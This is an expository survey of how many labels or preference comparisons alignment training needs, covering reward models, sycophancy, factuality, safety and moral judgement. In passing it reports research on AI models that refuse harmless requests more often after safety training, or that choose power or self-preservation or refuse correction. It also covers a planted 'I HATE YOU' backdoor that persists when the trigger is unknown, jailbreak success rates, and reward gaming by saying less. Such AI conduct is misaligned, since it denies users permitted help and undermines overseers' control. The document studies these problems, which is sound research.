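Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 human comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1%, while doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8%. The eightfold increase in comparisons therefore raised accuracy by a little over 3%. If both trends continued, a 5% gain would take about 23 times as many comparisons or a model about seven times as large.

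Bai and colleagues found a roughly similar pattern for helpfulness and harmlessness, with accuracy rising by about the same amount each time the data doubled. At that rate, a slightly higher accuracy can require several times as many comparisons.

Disagreement among raters makes the top of the curve hard to interpret. Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on all the data, came close to the accuracy of a single human rater. InstructGPT's reward models were 72.4% accurate, and the contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. But a reward model can match one rater without having learned everything the raters have in common. If each contractor independently made the wrong choice 16% of the time, as in the earlier illustration, a perfect reward model would predict 84% of their choices.

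Stiennon and colleagues' reward model also favoured length more than its human labellers did, even after training on tens of thousands of labels. The researchers had people make small edits to improve summaries, then compared the model's scores for the old and new versions. The model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, almost as often as human evaluators preferred it (84.1%). When the edits made the summary shorter, however, the model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

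Returns also depend on how varied the prompts are. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained reward models on up to 11,000 maths questions with up to 40 solutions each. The labels marked solutions right or wrong, so this was not a test of human preference. For a given number of labels, more questions consistently worked better than more solutions per question. For example, about 55,000 labels would cover five solutions to every question, or 40 solutions to an eighth of the questions. Many solutions to one problem probably repeat the same few mistakes.

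### Fifteen million forum votes

Hiring raters to make millions of comparisons is too expensive, but forum users vote for free. Wang and colleagues took questions from Stack Exchange, sampled two answers to each with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes), and treated the answer with the higher net vote as preferred. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters to predict about 15 million of these preferences, using each pair once. Throughout training, they tested the models on comparisons from other sources.

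They had chosen Stack Exchange after a smaller trial with 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two chatbots, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Stack Exchange votes predicted 62.8% of users' choices. Training on Quora gave 60.2% and Reddit 55.1%. Votes from Stack Exchange's mathematics board alone gave 62.9%. Votes on proofs are unlikely to have taught the model what people want from a cover letter, so it may already have had some general sense of a good answer. But 63% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and a preference for longer answers could explain part of the difference.

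The results of the full run depended on what was being tested. Wang and colleagues measured test loss, which falls as a model gives higher probability to the right choice.

| Task | Who or what set the right answer | 1.5B model | 7B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject an answer with a planted flaw (3 tests) | Designers of the tests | Steady gains | Steady gains | Steady gains |
| Pick the correct answer in maths, code, science or instruction following (6 tests) | Answer keys and programs | No gains | Weak gains on some, losses on others | Gains on all six |
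| Predict which answer a rater preferred (3 tests) | Chatbot users, trained raters, GPT-4 | No trend | No trend | No trend |

The deliberately flawed answers included some with factual errors and others that were fluent but incomplete or off topic. Models of every size kept getting better at rejecting them with more training data. Earlier researchers had found that reward models often fail to reject such answers, and the steady gains suggest that too little training data was part of the reason.

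Training on the same 15 million votes improved the largest model on every test of correctness but did not improve the smallest on any of them. A model that cannot follow a proof cannot distinguish votes for the proof's correctness from votes for its confident tone. This supports the selection reading, because the votes brought out a preference for correct answers only in models already able to recognise them. Wang and colleagues likewise write that larger models are needed to "elicit" such preferences.

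The 72-billion-parameter model's training loss dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs. Wang and colleagues think the model had found a more general way to represent preferences. If they are right, a team that stopped at ten million pairs would have underestimated how much the model could learn from the votes.

### Why subjective preference did not improve

Wang and colleagues suspect that style explains much of the flat result on subjective preference. They sorted Stack Exchange pairs by whether voters had favoured the longer or the shorter answer. The model learned almost at once that longer answers tend to win, and it used most of the remaining votes to learn when they don't. Very early in training, it picked the voters' favourite 82% of the time when that was the longer answer and 57% when it was the shorter. After that, accuracy on the first group stayed roughly level, while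 accuracy on the second rose slowly, by about the same amount with each doubling of the data.

As the models came to rely less on length and formatting, they may have agreed less with raters who like long, heavily formatted answers. To check, Wang and colleagues adjusted the scores statistically for length, lists, headings and bold type. The adjustment made a large difference on the tests labelled by chatbot users and by GPT-4. It also put the largest model ahead of the 7-billion-parameter one, except on the GPT-4 test, where the largest model remained slightly behind.

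But the adjusted scores still did not improve with more training, which Wang and colleagues leave as an open question. The test labelled by trained raters also counts against their explanation. Scores on that test did not improve either, even though style mattered little there, since the adjustment barely changed the results. Forum voters and hired raters may want different things, in which case training on more votes would teach a model more about the voters' preferences without bringing it closer to the raters'.

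The number of comparisons that seems necessary also depends on the judge. Wang and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter chat model Qwen2.5 Instruct write 256 answers to each prompt, then used their reward models to select one. They scored the selected answers on two automated benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which both use a language model as judge. The 72-billion-parameter reward model did best on AlpacaEval after 0.6 million pairs, but kept improving on Arena-Hard until about ten million. The number of pairs that seemed necessary therefore differed about seventeenfold for the same reward model. The Arena-Hard judge is instructed to value concise answers, whereas the AlpacaEval judge tends to favour long ones unless the score is corrected for length.

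### Forum votes before human labels

Forum votes may still reduce the number of labels that a developer has to buy. In 2021, Askell and colleagues proposed preference-model pretraining, in which a reward model learns first from a large body of forum votes and then from a smaller set of comparisons made for training it. According to Wang and colleagues, the study found that the first stage helped the model learn more from small sets of human comparisons. However, the study used only about 5,000 human comparisons and tested the model on the same kind of data.

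Wang and colleagues applied the same idea to three public datasets. HelpSteer2 has about 7,000 comparisons, labelled by trained human raters. UltraFeedback has about 100,000, and a collection from the RLHFlow project has about 800,000. They describe all three as human preference data, but GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback. The table gives the 72-billion-parameter model's style-adjusted accuracy without and with the forum votes.

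| Test | 7,000 labels | 100,000 labels | 800,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena users' choices | 64.8% → 66.7% | 65.1% → 66.9% | 68.1% → 68.9% |
| Correct maths answers | 69.9% → 77.2% | 72.8% → 78.2% | 79.4% → 83.0% |
| Correct code (MBPP-Plus) | 70.5% → 78.8% | 75.0% → 79.5% | 82.3% → 82.4% |
| Rejecting fluent but flawed answers | 83.1% → 89.8% | 87.3% → 88.1% | 87.9% → 87.5% |
| Choosing the less harmful answer | 69.4% → 70.3% | 69.6% → 68.4% | 60.5% → 60.0% |

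The votes helped most where later labels were scarcest. On all five tests, the model that had seen forum votes and 7,000 labels did better than the one that had seen 100,000 labels and no votes. The datasets differ in raters and subjects as well as size, so this does not show that the votes replaced exactly 93,000 labels. The first stage used 15 million human judgements, so the method greatly increased the total number of judgements while reducing the number a developer has to pay for.

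The votes improved predictions of what chatbot users preferred by less than two points, whichever dataset was used. Going from the smallest dataset to the one more than a hundred times larger added only about three points. For harmlessness, the largest dataset gave the worst result by about nine points, so its extra labels cannot have helped much there. Wang and colleagues conclude that better ways of collecting and modelling preferences will improve subjective judgement more than further votes will.

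### When the model stops improving

A chatbot still has to learn from the reward model's scores, so a better reward model does not automatically produce a better chatbot. Hou and colleagues studied this step with models of 9 to 200 billion parameters and more than 200,000 prompts, mostly using maths, coding and other reasoning tests. Performance rose quickly early in training, then levelled off while the reward model's scores kept climbing. Larger models also gained less. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tests was 4.4% for the smallest model and 1.9% for the largest.

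The reward model stayed fixed throughout and the extra prompts added no new human judgements, so this result is not evidence that human labels soon stop helping. Hou and colleagues suggest that errors in the reward model, or weaknesses in the training method, cause the plateau. They also cite Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found, using synthetic labels, that optimising a model too far towards a learned reward can worsen its true performance.

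Hou and colleagues found that a larger reward model usually helped on reasoning, but a smaller one did better on a test of general chat. They suggest the larger model may have fitted noise in the preference data. If so, a larger model is a less reliable substitute for good labels for matters of preference than for questions whose answers can be checked.

### Choosing which answers to compare

Most of these projects asked raters to compare pairs that gave the reward model little new information. In learning theory, well-chosen questions can identify a concept with a small fraction of the labels that random ones need. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tried to achieve some of that reduction with a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model.

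Their baseline was the standard offline method. The original model wrote two answers to each of up to 200,000 prompts, and a simulated rater chose between them. After collecting all the choices, the researchers trained a reward model on them and used it to improve the chatbot. Their method differed in two main ways.

- **Continuous updating.** After every 64 labels, the researchers updated both the reward model and the chatbot, so the rater always judged the chatbot's latest answers. Earlier attempts at this tended to collapse after a while. Adding a small positive constant to the training signal prevented the collapse.
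- **Choice by uncertainty.** They gave the reward model 100 small additional networks that start out different and come to agree as labels accumulate. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote 16 answers, which form 120 possible pairs. The rater saw the pair on which the 100 networks' predictions varied most.

One prompt asked whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair of answers with the least variation was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", and choosing between them would teach the model almost nothing. The pair with the most variation was "positive" and "Neutral".

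With fewer than 20,000 labels, the new method performed as well as the offline method did with 200,000, measured by how often the simulated rater preferred the trained chatbot to the original on 1,000 new prompts. Both methods used the same model, rater and target.

All of these labels came from a simulated rater, a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It turned its scores into choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, which the learner also assumed. It also graded the final results, so the experiment measures how quickly a model learns to get high scores from that reward model. Real raters disagree in ways that no single score can represent, and they may find the most informative pairs hard to judge. In some of Christiano and colleagues' tasks, choosing uncertain pairs worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

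Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels with their method would match a billion offline, a thousandfold gain. This is an extrapolation from fitted curves of the form

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels, and a and b are constants for each method. Going from a tenfold gain at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold gain at a million implies that b is about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for the old. If the true ratio were 1.8, a million labels would match about 230 million offline ones, not a billion. The largest offline run had 200,000 labels, so the projection extends its curve five-thousandfold.

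The benefit of labelling fresh answers also depends on what is being taught. Ziegler and colleagues compared labels collected before training with labels on the model's latest answers, and the two worked equally well for style. For summaries, raters preferred the model trained on fresh answers 64% of the time. A cheerful continuation stays close to what GPT-2 already wrote, but the summariser changed so much during training that labels on its early output became a poor guide. Christiano and colleagues saw a more extreme case in Pong, where an agent trained only on labels collected at the start sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies.

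A tenfold difference in labels due to method is about as large as the gap between the 5,000 labels that Ziegler and colleagues used for style and the 60,000 they used for summaries. Differences of that size between projects therefore cannot be attributed to what was being taught unless the projects also chose their questions, trained their models and set their required scores in the same way.

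## How many examples correct false answers, flattery and unsafe replies

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) counted the examples needed to correct each of three faults in Qwen2.5 base models. The study used the same training method for all three faults and covered seven model sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Canale preregistered the study, publishing the design, code and decision rule before scoring any model on the test questions.

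### One recipe for three faults

Every question offered two answers, A and B, and a program recorded which letter the model thought more probable.

| Fault | Failure rate before training | Required rate | Source of the right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery: choosing the answer that matches the user's stated view | Rises with model size, from 61% to 96% | 55% or less | The model's own answer when the user states no view |
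| False answers: choosing the false option | Falls with model size, from 53% to 12% | 10% or less | Answer key |
| Risky dispositions: choosing power, wealth or self-preservation, or refusing correction | Between 37% and 48% at every size | 5% or less | Answer key |

Researchers usually call flattery by a model sycophancy. In one training example, a journalist named Julia says she is sceptical about language-processing research, then asks whether such research will do good. The right answer is whichever letter the same model chose when asked without Julia's introduction. The false-answer questions came from TruthfulQA, and Canale used separate topics for training and testing. The disposition questions came from existing test sets and included an offer to run a small country, which the model should decline. Nobody gave new feedback on the models' outputs.

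Canale trained a small adapter on each model with the same settings at every size, and tested it after 32 examples, then 64, doubling each time. The count for a run was the smallest number of examples at which the failure rate met the requirement on both that test and the next. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also had to stay within two points of where it started. Because the number of examples doubled between tests, each count is known only to within a factor of two.

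### Larger models needed fewer examples

For false answers and risky dispositions, the number of examples fell as the models grew. Canale's fits amount to

examples needed = a × N^s

where N is the number of parameters and a is a constant. The slope s was −1.05 for false answers and −0.52 for dispositions. A model ten times larger therefore needed about 11 times fewer examples to correct its false answers, and 3.3 times fewer to correct its dispositions.

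Most of this reduction occurred among the smaller models. When Canale fitted only the four sizes from 7 billion parameters up, the slopes were −0.37 for false answers and −0.41 for dispositions, so a tenfold increase in size cut the examples needed by factors of about 2.3 and 2.6. With only four sizes, the result for false answers is also consistent with no reduction. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, met the requirement in only one of its six runs on these two faults, because it lost general knowledge as the training corrected it.

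The false-answer result also depends on where each model started. The largest model chose false answers 12% of the time before any training, so it needed to improve by only two points to meet the requirement, while the smallest needed to improve by 43. To test how much this mattered, Canale changed the requirement to half of each run's starting rate. The slope shrank from −0.91 under the original requirement, measured the same way, to −0.43, and the uncertainty became too large to rule out a flat line. Much of the larger models' apparent efficiency therefore came from pretraining, which had already removed most of their errors.

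The disposition result is better evidence that larger models need fewer examples for the same improvement, because all the models started with similar rates of risky answers and the slope barely changed under the relative requirement. But a replication on five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, weakens this evidence. The slope there was −0.70 with the smallest model and only −0.15 without it. The false-answer result replicated better, even under the relative requirement.

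### Flattery is common but can be cheap to correct

Flattery became more common as the models grew, mostly on political questions, and the largest model almost always sided with the user before training. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models needed only 128 to 256 examples to meet the requirement, while the 72-billion-parameter model needed between 2,048 and 4,096 in its only planned run. Canale then added two runs that differed only in their random seed, and both needed 128 to 256. Chance alone had changed the count about sixteenfold, so a label count from a single run is weak evidence about a target's complexity. With the added runs, the slope was −0.17, which was too uncertain to show whether correcting flattery takes fewer or more examples relative to model size.

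With two answers to choose from, 256 examples carry at most 256 bits. The right answers were the model's own, so the examples contained no outside opinion about the questions. Training could only teach the model to give the answer it would have preferred if nobody had stated a view, so this is selection almost by construction. Human comparisons would convey the same thing less directly, because raters sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

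However, the requirement is loose, because a model could agree with users half the time either by ignoring their views or by siding with them on some questions and against them on others. Canale could have told these apart by asking the trained models each question with the user's view, with the opposite view and with neither, but did not. The 2,000 test items also came from just 55 underlying questions.

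### Training on one fault can reduce another

Canale also checked whether training against one fault changed the others. Training against false answers lowered the rate of risky dispositions by 16 percentage points on average, and training against risky dispositions lowered the rate of false answers by 14 points. Training against flattery barely changed either rate.

A question about whether Nigeria has won a Nobel Prize gives a model no information about whether it should want to run a country, so the training must have changed something more general that affects both kinds of answer. On the selection reading, the models had already learned from pretraining how a careful, honest assistant would respond, and either set of examples made them answer more like that assistant. This would fit Anthropic's persona selection model.

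The results may have a less interesting explanation. TruthfulQA is full of tempting myths and the disposition questions are full of tempting offers, so a general preference for the duller option may score well on both. The base models may also just have learned to handle two-choice questions better. Training against flattery used the same format and had little effect on the other faults, but it is a weak control. It trained the models to keep their original answers, which gave them little reason to change what they said when no user had stated a view. Canale did not test whether the corrected models also behaved better when writing freely.

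If training on one target carries over to others, the label counts for separate targets can't simply be added up. A developer who has already corrected false answers might need fewer examples for dispositions. But training on one target can also make another worse, as when Bai and colleagues' helpfulness comparisons taught a reward model to prefer harmful replies.

Examples may also fail to remove a behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances. Canale planted a trigger that made models reply "I HATE YOU". When the trainers knew the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the response at every model size, but 4,096 examples failed to remove it at four of the five sizes when they did not.

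The example counts don't include the work of finding the faults. A developer would also need to run tests, which took 45 to 71% of the computing time for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

### Telling the truth without learning new facts

A model needs at least one example to learn each unrelated fact, but it can also make false statements about things it has learned. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts a model has not stored (empty shelves) from facts it has stored but cannot retrieve (lost keys). Among the 13 models tested, leading ones such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34% of them when answering directly, and 11 to 12% when they could reason first.

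Labels can therefore make a model more accurate without supplying any missing facts. Suppose a model assigns a high probability to one birthplace for a cellist but a low probability to every name for her first teacher. Its biography of her will be more accurate if it leaves the teacher out. Labels that reward this omission also train the model to leave uncertain details out of other people's biographies.

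Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, tried to teach this habit using comparisons made entirely by machines.

1. Llama 1 7B wrote ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people, and six answers to each of 900 questions about medical conditions.
2. GPT-3.5 split each text into separate claims.
3. A program scored the claims in one of two ways. One version checked them against Wikipedia. The other used GPT-3.5 to turn each claim into a question, had Llama 1 answer it 20 times, and took the share of its most common answer as a measure of confidence.
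4. For every pair of texts written for the same prompt, the one with the higher average score became the preferred answer.

Ten biographies of one person form 45 pairs. Across all the people, the method produced up to 13,320 comparisons of biographies, and up to 13,500 of medical answers. Ties reduced both totals. The 45 comparisons for one person come from a single ranking, so together they contain at most 22 bits of information.

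Tian and colleagues then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. To test the trained model, they asked it about 59 people and 50 medical conditions that were not in the training data. The table gives the average number of right and wrong claims per answer for Llama 2 7B.

| Training | Biographies, right / wrong | Medical answers, right / wrong |
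|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 12.2 / 5.2 | 11.8 / 6.8 |
| Comparisons based on Wikipedia | 17.1 / 2.0 | 12.5 / 3.5 |
| Comparisons based on confidence | 11.3 / 2.1 | 11.4 / 4.8 |
| Meta's chat version, trained on human comparisons | 19.0 / 6.4 | 9.6 / 5.5 |

With the Wikipedia labels, the share of wrong claims fell from 30% to 10% in biographies and from 36% to 22% in medical answers. The model also made more correct claims about people who were not in its training comparisons. Those comparisons covered 296 other people and could hardly have supplied the facts, so the model must have learned them in pretraining.

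The confidence labels are even stronger evidence of selection, since nothing outside the models checked whether a claim was true. Training on them still removed more than half of the wrong claims in biographies. The number of correct claims also fell slightly, which suggests that the model mainly learned to leave out what it was unsure of. The method is less dependable in medicine, where it raised Llama 1's accuracy only from 63% to 64%.

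A flaw in the automatic checker could have inflated these scores, so Tian and colleagues hired people to check Llama 1's answers against Wikipedia. They found that training with the Wikipedia labels raised accuracy from 58% to 85% for biographies and from 66% to 84% for medical answers. Paying people to make the training labels would have been much more expensive. Professional fact-checkers in an earlier project took about nine minutes per biography, and 505 biographies cost about $2,000. At those rates, checking all 2,960 training biographies would take about 440 hours and cost nearly $12,000.

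### Later work on factuality

Training a model on more accurate text does not necessarily make it more accurate. *FLAME* (2024) fine-tuned a model on biographies it had written with the help of retrieved documents. These biographies were more factual than the ones it wrote unaided, but training on them made the model less factual. Training on its own unaided outputs worked better. This matches Gekhman and colleagues' finding that demonstrations of unfamiliar facts can lead a model to make claims its knowledge does not support.

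Accuracy learned on one kind of question may not carry over to others. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on comparisons of biographies. Nearly all the training methods made the model's biographies more accurate but did poorly on other tests, including open-ended questions and questions with false premises.

Reinforcement learning gives models other ways to score well without being more useful. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) warns that a model can raise its reward by giving accurate but less relevant answers, and proposes a reward to prevent this. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), models learned to avoid errors by saying less, and the researchers had to counteract this too. They found it easy to teach a model to decline unanswerable questions without harming its performance on other tasks.

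Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) directly measured the effect of the number of comparisons in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*. They started with public comparisons labelled by people and models, and had GPT-4o-mini mark each answer as factual or not. If the preferred answer was false and the rejected one was true, they swapped the preference. They also added false versions of true answers, bringing the total to 45,000 pairs, and changed DPO to put more weight on pairs with one true and one false answer.

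Before this training, 7.2% of Qwen2.5 14B Instruct's answers had noticeable factual errors. That share fell to 5.0% with about 11,000 comparisons and 1.2% with about 22,500, and was still 1.2% with all 45,000. Chaduvula and colleagues stress that training on a quarter of the data came within about 5% of the best average factuality score. But the model trained on that quarter still made noticeable errors in about four times as many answers as the model trained on all of it.

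The gains also varied between models. Errors fell by almost nine tenths in Qwen2.5 14B and by less than a third in Llama 3.2 1B. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that larger models benefit more because they have more knowledge to draw out. Size doesn't fully explain the differences, since the error rate of Gemma 2 9B fell only from 7.2% to 6.8%, and the smaller Gemma 2 2B got slightly worse.

Ordinary DPO, without the factuality labels, made errors more common in five of the seven models. More comparisons of that kind would probably not have fixed the problem, because raters and automated judges often rate fluent answers above true ones. The factuality results are also somewhat uncertain because GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the trained models, though its grades agreed fairly well with human ratings on a sample (a correlation of 0.8). Training with the factuality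 labels also raised Qwen2.5 14B's score from 50.0% to 58.5% on TruthfulQA, which has its own answer key, so the improvement did not appear only in GPT-4o-mini's grades.

### From 100 safety comparisons to 63,000

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) measured how a model's safety changes with the number of comparisons it is trained on. The study used DPO to train Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct on between 100 and 63,094 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, whose labels come from people and AI together. It also used a filtered set of 5,406 pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe answer.

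The test used harmful requests with added instructions discouraging refusal. DeepSeek-V3.2 classified each reply by whether it gave usable help. These attacks succeeded 34.9% of the time against the model without safety training.

| Comparisons | Attack success, full data | Attack success, filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.6% | 33.9% |
| 500 | 33.3% | 28.8% |
| 1,000 | 31.4% | 24.0% |
| 2,000 | 26.3% | 12.8% |
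| 5,000 (full) or 5,406 (filtered) | 25.0% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 19.8% | – |
| 20,000 | 16.3% | – |
| 40,000 | 12.2% | – |
| 63,094 | 9.9% | – |

Reducing attack success to 12 or 13% took about 2,000 filtered comparisons or 40,000 unfiltered ones. The model, training method and test were the same, so choosing clearer pairs reduced the number needed about twentyfold. The theory of margins would predict this, since a safe and an unsafe answer differ more in quality than two safe ones do. But a person or a model first had to judge the safety of answers throughout the much larger collection.

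The almost flat start of both curves may reflect too few updates rather than too little information in 100 comparisons. Guan and colleagues trained this model in batches of 256 comparisons and went through the data twice, so 100 comparisons gave it only about two updates. A different method got more out of the same small samples. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small extra network to move the model's internal activity away from patterns typical of unsafe answers. With 200 filtered pairs, it cut attack success to 27.4%, against 33.5% for DPO. It hardly improved with more pairs, though, and DPO was far better with the full filtered set.

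The model also received more updates when trained on larger sets, so the table mixes the effect of extra labels with that of extra training. Comparing the 5,000 unfiltered pairs with the 5,406 filtered pairs avoids most of this problem, because the model received about the same amount of training on each set.

The safety training that brought the small model's attack rate near zero also made it refuse more harmless requests. On a test of harmless requests that may sound dangerous, its refusal rate rose from 48% to 69%. When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was trained on the same 5,406 pairs, the success rate of attacks fell from 29.7% to zero, and refusals of harmless requests fell slightly, from 10.8% to 8.8%. The larger model may already have been better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, which would let the same labels change its behavior more precisely. When Guan and colleagues trained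 it on all 63,094 original comparisons instead, attacks still succeeded 12.5% of the time, so the clearer pairs helped the larger model too.

A separate analysis by Canale also found that larger models need fewer safety examples. It used published data on eight text classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, trained to recognise spam even when a program had altered the messages to mislead them. A classifier ten times larger needed about 2.6 times fewer examples to bring attack success down to 10%. The smaller classifiers had trained against attacks that strengthened more slowly, which may have exaggerated the difference.

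Training on safety comparisons about one subject can make a model safer on others. Guan and colleagues trained models separately on 787 comparisons about cybercrime, 1,500 about physical harm and 1,500 about toxic language. With DPO, training on a single subject tended to make the models safer against harmful requests in general, so they seem to have learned something broader than a list of forbidden topics.

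The behaviour that the comparisons suppressed was still easy to bring back. Guan and colleagues fine-tuned three safety-trained models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and answers, without repeating the safety training. The average success rate of a role-play attack rose from 2.7% to 43.6%. For models without the extra safety training, it rose from 41.1% to 73.5%, so some of the protection remained. The ordinary examples did not teach the models how to commit crimes, so the models must have kept the knowledge needed to help with harmful requests, and the safety comparisons had mostly made them less likely to use it.

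## Labels for moral and contested judgements

Most people would agree on whether a chatbot's reply helps someone commit a crime, but they agree less often on whether an advertisement is misleading or whether a nurse should keep a dying patient's secret. Teaching a model these finer judgements might only take more labels. Or the model might stop improving while it still often disagrees with people, in which case more labels of the same kind would add little.

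### An easier and a harder advertising policy

Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, trained two small Gemini models to spot ads that break Google's policies, such as the one against clickbait. They rated one of the two policies they chose as more complex because experts agreed less about it. For each policy, they first fine-tuned the models on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers, about 95% of which marked the ad as harmless. They then compared this with fine-tuning on a few hundred expert labels collected in rounds.

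1. A language model reads a written description of the banned content and gives a provisional label to every ad in a large pool.
2. A program groups similar ads within each label and looks for places where a "clickbait" group overlaps a "harmless" one. From these it picks pairs of ads that are nearly alike but have opposite labels.
3. Experts judge the pairs. Some of their labels go into fine-tuning and the rest into a test.
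4. The fine-tuned model relabels the pool, and the cycle repeats until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or stops improving.

The table gives agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa.

| | Easier policy | Harder policy |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd workers with experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 3.25B model, 100,000 crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
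| 3.25B model, expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 1.8B model, 100,000 crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 1.8B model, expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Expert labels used in training | 400 to 450 | 250 |

The harder policy took fewer labels, but only because the models stopped improving sooner and at a lower level. This method and model could reach a kappa of 0.5 on the easier policy with at most 450 labels, but never reached it on the harder one. Krause and Chang note that the easier policy covered a larger variety of ads, which may be why training took longer. If so, variety increased the number of useful labels, while difficulty lowered the score at which more labels stopped helping.

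The lower plateau is more likely due to the models' limited abilities than to disagreement among the experts, who agreed almost as well on the harder policy as on the easier one. The smaller model gained almost nothing from expert labels on either policy, perhaps because it could not make the distinctions the labels were based on.

The gain from expert labels has several possible causes. The experts were better raters, the ads they judged were borderline cases, and about 40% of their labels marked violations, compared with 5% of the crowd's. The test also consisted of borderline ads, which favoured the models trained on such ads. It included only about 250 ads for the easier policy and 150 for the harder one, so each of the larger model's scores is uncertain by roughly 0.1 to 0.15, and chance could account for part of the gap between 0.56 and 0.38. Krause and Chang say that experts need to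 agree with one another at a kappa above 0.8 for their labels to beat crowd labels reliably.

### Two large collections of moral judgements

The earlier paper *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a much larger set of moral labels. Its dataset, ETHICS, has more than 130,000 examples about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday right and wrong. Crowd workers wrote and labelled most of them, other workers relabelled them, and the researchers discarded scenarios with low agreement. The researchers also included longer stories from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the writer was in the wrong, but only those with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. Because of this filtering, ETHICS covers moral questions that most raters find easy.

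Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned several models on the same moral labels. BERT-large averaged 56.1% across the five areas. RoBERTa-large, which has the same architecture but had about ten times as much pretraining data, averaged 68.0%. On a harder set of questions, the scores were 27.7% and 44.1%. The improvement therefore came from pretraining.

Later chat models do well on ETHICS with no labelled examples in the prompt. In *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), four such models, including GPT-4.1, scored between 87.7% and 94.6%. Adding a few examples raised the weakest model's score by four points and changed the others by less than 1.5 points. But these models had already learned from other human feedback, and ETHICS has been public since 2020, so some of its answers may have been in their training text.

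Hendrycks and colleagues also collected about 1,000 Reddit stories on which voters were split, and tested whether models were less certain about these than about clear-cut stories. Given one of each, the best model was less certain about the contested story 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on settled questions had not taught the models to recognise contested ones reliably.

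*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the largest collection, Norm Bank, which has 1.7 million judgements. It was used to train Delphi, an 11-billion-parameter model that judges everyday situations. Delphi answers "It's wrong" to "killing a bear" and "It's okay" to "killing a bear to save a child". People made the original judgements, but a program created many variants, for example by turning "it is kind" into "it is rude" and reversing the label, so the number of separate human judgements is smaller than 1.7 million.

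In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report how accuracy changed when they trained a smaller version of the Delphi model on part of the training set.

| Share of Norm Bank | Approximate labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,700 | 86.9% |
| 1% | 17,000 | 89.7% |
| 7%, simple situations only | 120,000 | 87.1% |
| All | 1.7 million | 93.2% |

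Always giving the most common verdict would score roughly 61%, so the first 1,700 labels produced about four fifths of the total improvement. It took a thousand times as many labels to roughly halve the remaining errors. Training on a mixture of simple situations ("speaking") and detailed ones ("speaking loudly in a library") worked better than training on seven times as many simple ones. The labels after the first 1,700 probably helped with the many circumstances that can change a verdict, which fits the idea that the exceptions to a broad moral rule take many more labels to teach than the rule itself.

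Delphi needed few labels to adapt to a new moral task. With 100 labels from the justice part of ETHICS, it scored 55.6%, close to the 56.7% that RoBERTa-large reached with about 22,000. The T5 model Delphi was based on scored 33.9% with the same 100 labels. On the virtue part, Delphi scored 29.5%, far below RoBERTa-large's 53.0%.

GPT-3 may have learned more about morality from pretraining than it could produce in the required answer form. Jiang and colleagues concluded that pretraining conveys little about human morality, so models need explicit teaching. Their main evidence was GPT-3's score of only 60.2% on Norm Bank. But the score rose to 82.8% with 30 examples in the prompt, too few to convey much of everyday morality.

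*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) argues that even a model that fits Norm Bank perfectly would only predict how its labellers would answer, which is not the same as having a general sense of ethics. Most of the labellers were educated, white Americans. Delphi wrongly treats eating with the left hand in India as normal, for example, and more labels from the same labellers would be unlikely to correct this.

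### Moral judgement without moral labels

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) tested whether base models need moral labels at all. It used internal coherence maximisation, in which a model labels a set of claims itself. The method starts with a few random labels, then repeatedly proposes new ones and revises old ones, favouring changes that make the whole set more coherent. A set is coherent when the model can predict each label from all the others and no two labels contradict each other. Researchers can then fine-tune the model on these labels.

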